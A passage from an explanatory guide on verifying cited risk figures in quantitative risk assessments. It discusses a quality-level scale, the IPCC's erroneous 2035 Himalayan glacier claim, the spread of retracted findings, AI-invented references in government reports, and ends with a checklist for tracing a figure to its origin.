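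Rae and colleagues developed a scale for judging a complete QRA. They collected flaws from the literature, published reviews and their own experience, and sorted them into levels by how badly each could undermine the result. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws from the levels below.

| Level | Condition of the assessment | A flaw in its use of borrowed figures |
|---|---|---|
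| 1, unrepeatable | Readers can't reconstruct what the analysts did | It refers to a source that readers can't obtain |
| 2, invalid | Flaws outweigh the uncertainty under study | It ignores available data |
| 3, valid but inaccurate | Flaws are about as large as that uncertainty | It uses historical data without asking whether they still apply |
| 4, accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree | It extrapolates in a way that experts dispute |
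| Ω, ideal | No systematic uncertainty remains | None, but nobody can reach this level |

The model ranks missing documentation below wrong data, even though a QRA with an unavailable source could still have the right answer. Rae and colleagues argue that a competent engineer can use a flawed but fully documented QRA for some purposes by allowing for its flaws, whereas nobody can safely use one without documentation. A strict reading of the model would put a QRA that relies on HSE's LNG rates at level 1, because the report behind them is confidential. That seems harsh when the regulator itself recommends the rates, but the rating does show readers what is missing.

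Rae and colleagues call the model a hypothesis. They assigned its levels by their own judgement, so readers should treat the model as a list of questions, not a measurement.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a report on the effects of warming. Its chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate, and that their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by then.

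The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which was based on an interview with the glaciologist Syed Hasnain. WWF credited the claim to a report by Hasnain's working group, but that report gives no such date.

*Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) also traces the area figures to a likely source, a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov. That report projected that the total area of glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In later citations, the figures were applied to Himalayan glaciers alone, and the date seems to have been changed from 2350 to 2035.

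A reader could have spotted the problem using only the chapter itself. The section predicted that the Himalayan glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres, but it put their existing area at about three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres. It also predicted that they would disappear by the same year, which contradicts the 100,000 figure. A nearby table gave one glacier's retreat as 135 metres a year, but its own figures (2,840 metres in 121 years) give about 23.

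One reviewer of the IPCC draft pointed out the contradiction between saying that the glaciers would disappear and saying that they would shrink. Another referred the authors to measurements of growing glaciers in the Karakoram range, and they replied that they had been unable to obtain the papers. The Japanese government asked how certain the statement was. The IPCC published the text largely unchanged. The InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies that examined the IPCC's procedures in 2010, found that the authors had not dealt with some of these comments adequately.

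In January 2010 the IPCC's leaders expressed regret, called the estimates poorly substantiated and admitted that the authors had not applied the panel's standards of evidence properly. The claim did not appear in the report's summary for policymakers. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a procedure for handling reported errors. Under the panel's current rules, newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and authors who want to use unpublished or hard-to-find material must assess its quality and supply a copy.

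These rules would exclude the *New Scientist* article but not necessarily the WWF report. They would work only if an author opened the WWF report and asked where the date came from.

The retraction applied only to the date, not to the claim that the glaciers were losing ice. A 2019 assessment by ICIMOD, a research centre in Kathmandu, projected that the wider region would lose about a third of its glacier ice by 2100 even if warming stopped at 1.5 °C.

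### Why corrections don't reach the copies

The IPCC corrected one sentence after worldwide publicity. Most corrections get far less attention, and the best data on what happens after them come from medicine.

Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction. Only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. An earlier study by Schneider and colleagues examined citations of a single retracted clinical trial with falsified data. It found that 107 of 112 citations made after the retraction did not mention it, including some made 11 years later.

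Many authors probably never saw the retraction notice. A publisher can mark the article on its own website, but not the copies that researchers have already saved. Other authors take the result from a review published before the retraction, which stays unchanged unless its own authors revise it.

Xu and colleagues (2025) removed retracted trials from 3,902 pooled analyses and recalculated the results. The direction of the result changed in 8.4% of the analyses and its statistical significance in 16%. Most of the conclusions held, but nobody could have known which ones would without recalculating them.

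Risk figures are harder to correct than journal articles. Some reference programs use databases of retractions to warn users when they cite a retracted paper, but no equivalent exists for a failure rate in a consultant's report. HSE's *Offshore accident and failure frequency data sources* recommends that publishers of failure data state the number of failures and the underlying population, and give users a way to report back. An analyst who keeps a list of the projects that use each figure can also warn those projects when it changes.

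### References written and checked by AI

AI tools can add false references faster than people can correct them, and some government documents already contain them. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited seven studies that did not exist. Later that year, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic found invented references in it. The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and listed 127 sources instead of 141. The department that commissioned the report said that the recommendations had not changed.

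Linardon and colleagues (2025) measured how often the same model invents references. They had it write six literature reviews on mental health, with 176 citations. The model invented about 20% of the citations, and 45% of the real ones contained errors such as a wrong date or identifier. It invented 6% of the citations for depression, but 28% and 29% for two less-studied disorders. A request for the failure rate of an unusual valve may be more like a request about the less-studied disorders than one about depression.

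Web access makes a language model less likely to invent sources, but it doesn't ensure that the sources support the model's claims. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested medical answers from several models and found that about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support in the sources it gave, even with web search. Much stronger models have come out since, so this figure is not an error rate for a report drafted in late 2026. Both problems are still reasons to check that each cited source exists and that it supports the claim.

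In July 2025, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports needed for a nuclear reactor licence, for people to check and refine. Because the tool draws on earlier licensing documents, it could accurately copy a failure rate that no longer applies. A reviewer who only confirmed that the reference exists would miss the error.

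AI can also do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues built a system that compares each statement with its source, and it agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time. Suppose a tool correctly judged 88% of both good and bad citations, and a report had 1,000 citations, 80 of them wrong. The tool would flag about 70 of the wrong citations, miss about 10, and also flag about 110 good ones. A person would then have about 180 passages to read instead of 1,000. Missing 10 of 80 errors is too many for the few figures that decide the result, so a person should read the sources for those figures whether or not the tool flags them.

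Such a tool checks whether the source supports the sentence. It would have approved the WWF citation for 2035.

### When checking is worth the cost

A check pays for itself if:

chance of a decisive error × chance of finding it × cost of the wrong decision > cost of the check

Suppose tracing a figure takes two days and costs €2,000, and would catch half of the errors that lead to a wrong planning decision. If a wrong decision would cost €1 million, tracing the figure is worthwhile when the chance of such an error is above 0.4%. For a figure that could change the cost by only €10,000, the chance would have to exceed 40%, and the analyst would do better to report the figure as unchecked.

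Whoever pays to check a figure is often not the one who benefits. If 50 consultancies each spent €2,000 tracing the same failure rate, the total would be €100,000, while one public record would cost little more than a single trace. This is the best argument for having regulators and publishers of data handbooks trace the rates. They should therefore also publish their reasons along with the rates wherever security allows.

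Good documentation alone does not show whether a model's results make sense, so RIVM (2025) wanted to try a large new model of loading accidents on a real case before adopting it.

### Checklist for a cited risk figure

1. **Decision.** Would a plausible error change the outcome? If not, write "not traced" and move on.
2. **Origin.** Open each cited document until you reach the one that produced the figure. If the trail stops, write "origin unknown".
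3. **Wording.** Compare the number, unit, definition and caveats with the original passage, and keep a copy of it.
4. **Kind.** Write down whether it is a count, calculation, expert judgement, target or placeholder.
5. **Evidence.** For a count, give the failures and the years or uses. For a judgement, give the number of experts and how somebody combined their answers.
6. **Setting.** Note differences in equipment, operating conditions, causes of failure and period.
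7. **Changes.** List every change with its reason, or "no reason found".
8. **Agreement.** Group matching sources by origin and count each group once.
9. **Range.** Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values.
10. **Corrections.** Look for errata, retractions and newer editions of every document in the chain.
11. **AI.** If a tool drafted or checked the text, open the sources for all decisive figures yourself.
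12. **Date.** Sign and date the record, set a date for the next check, and report any error to the publisher of the source.
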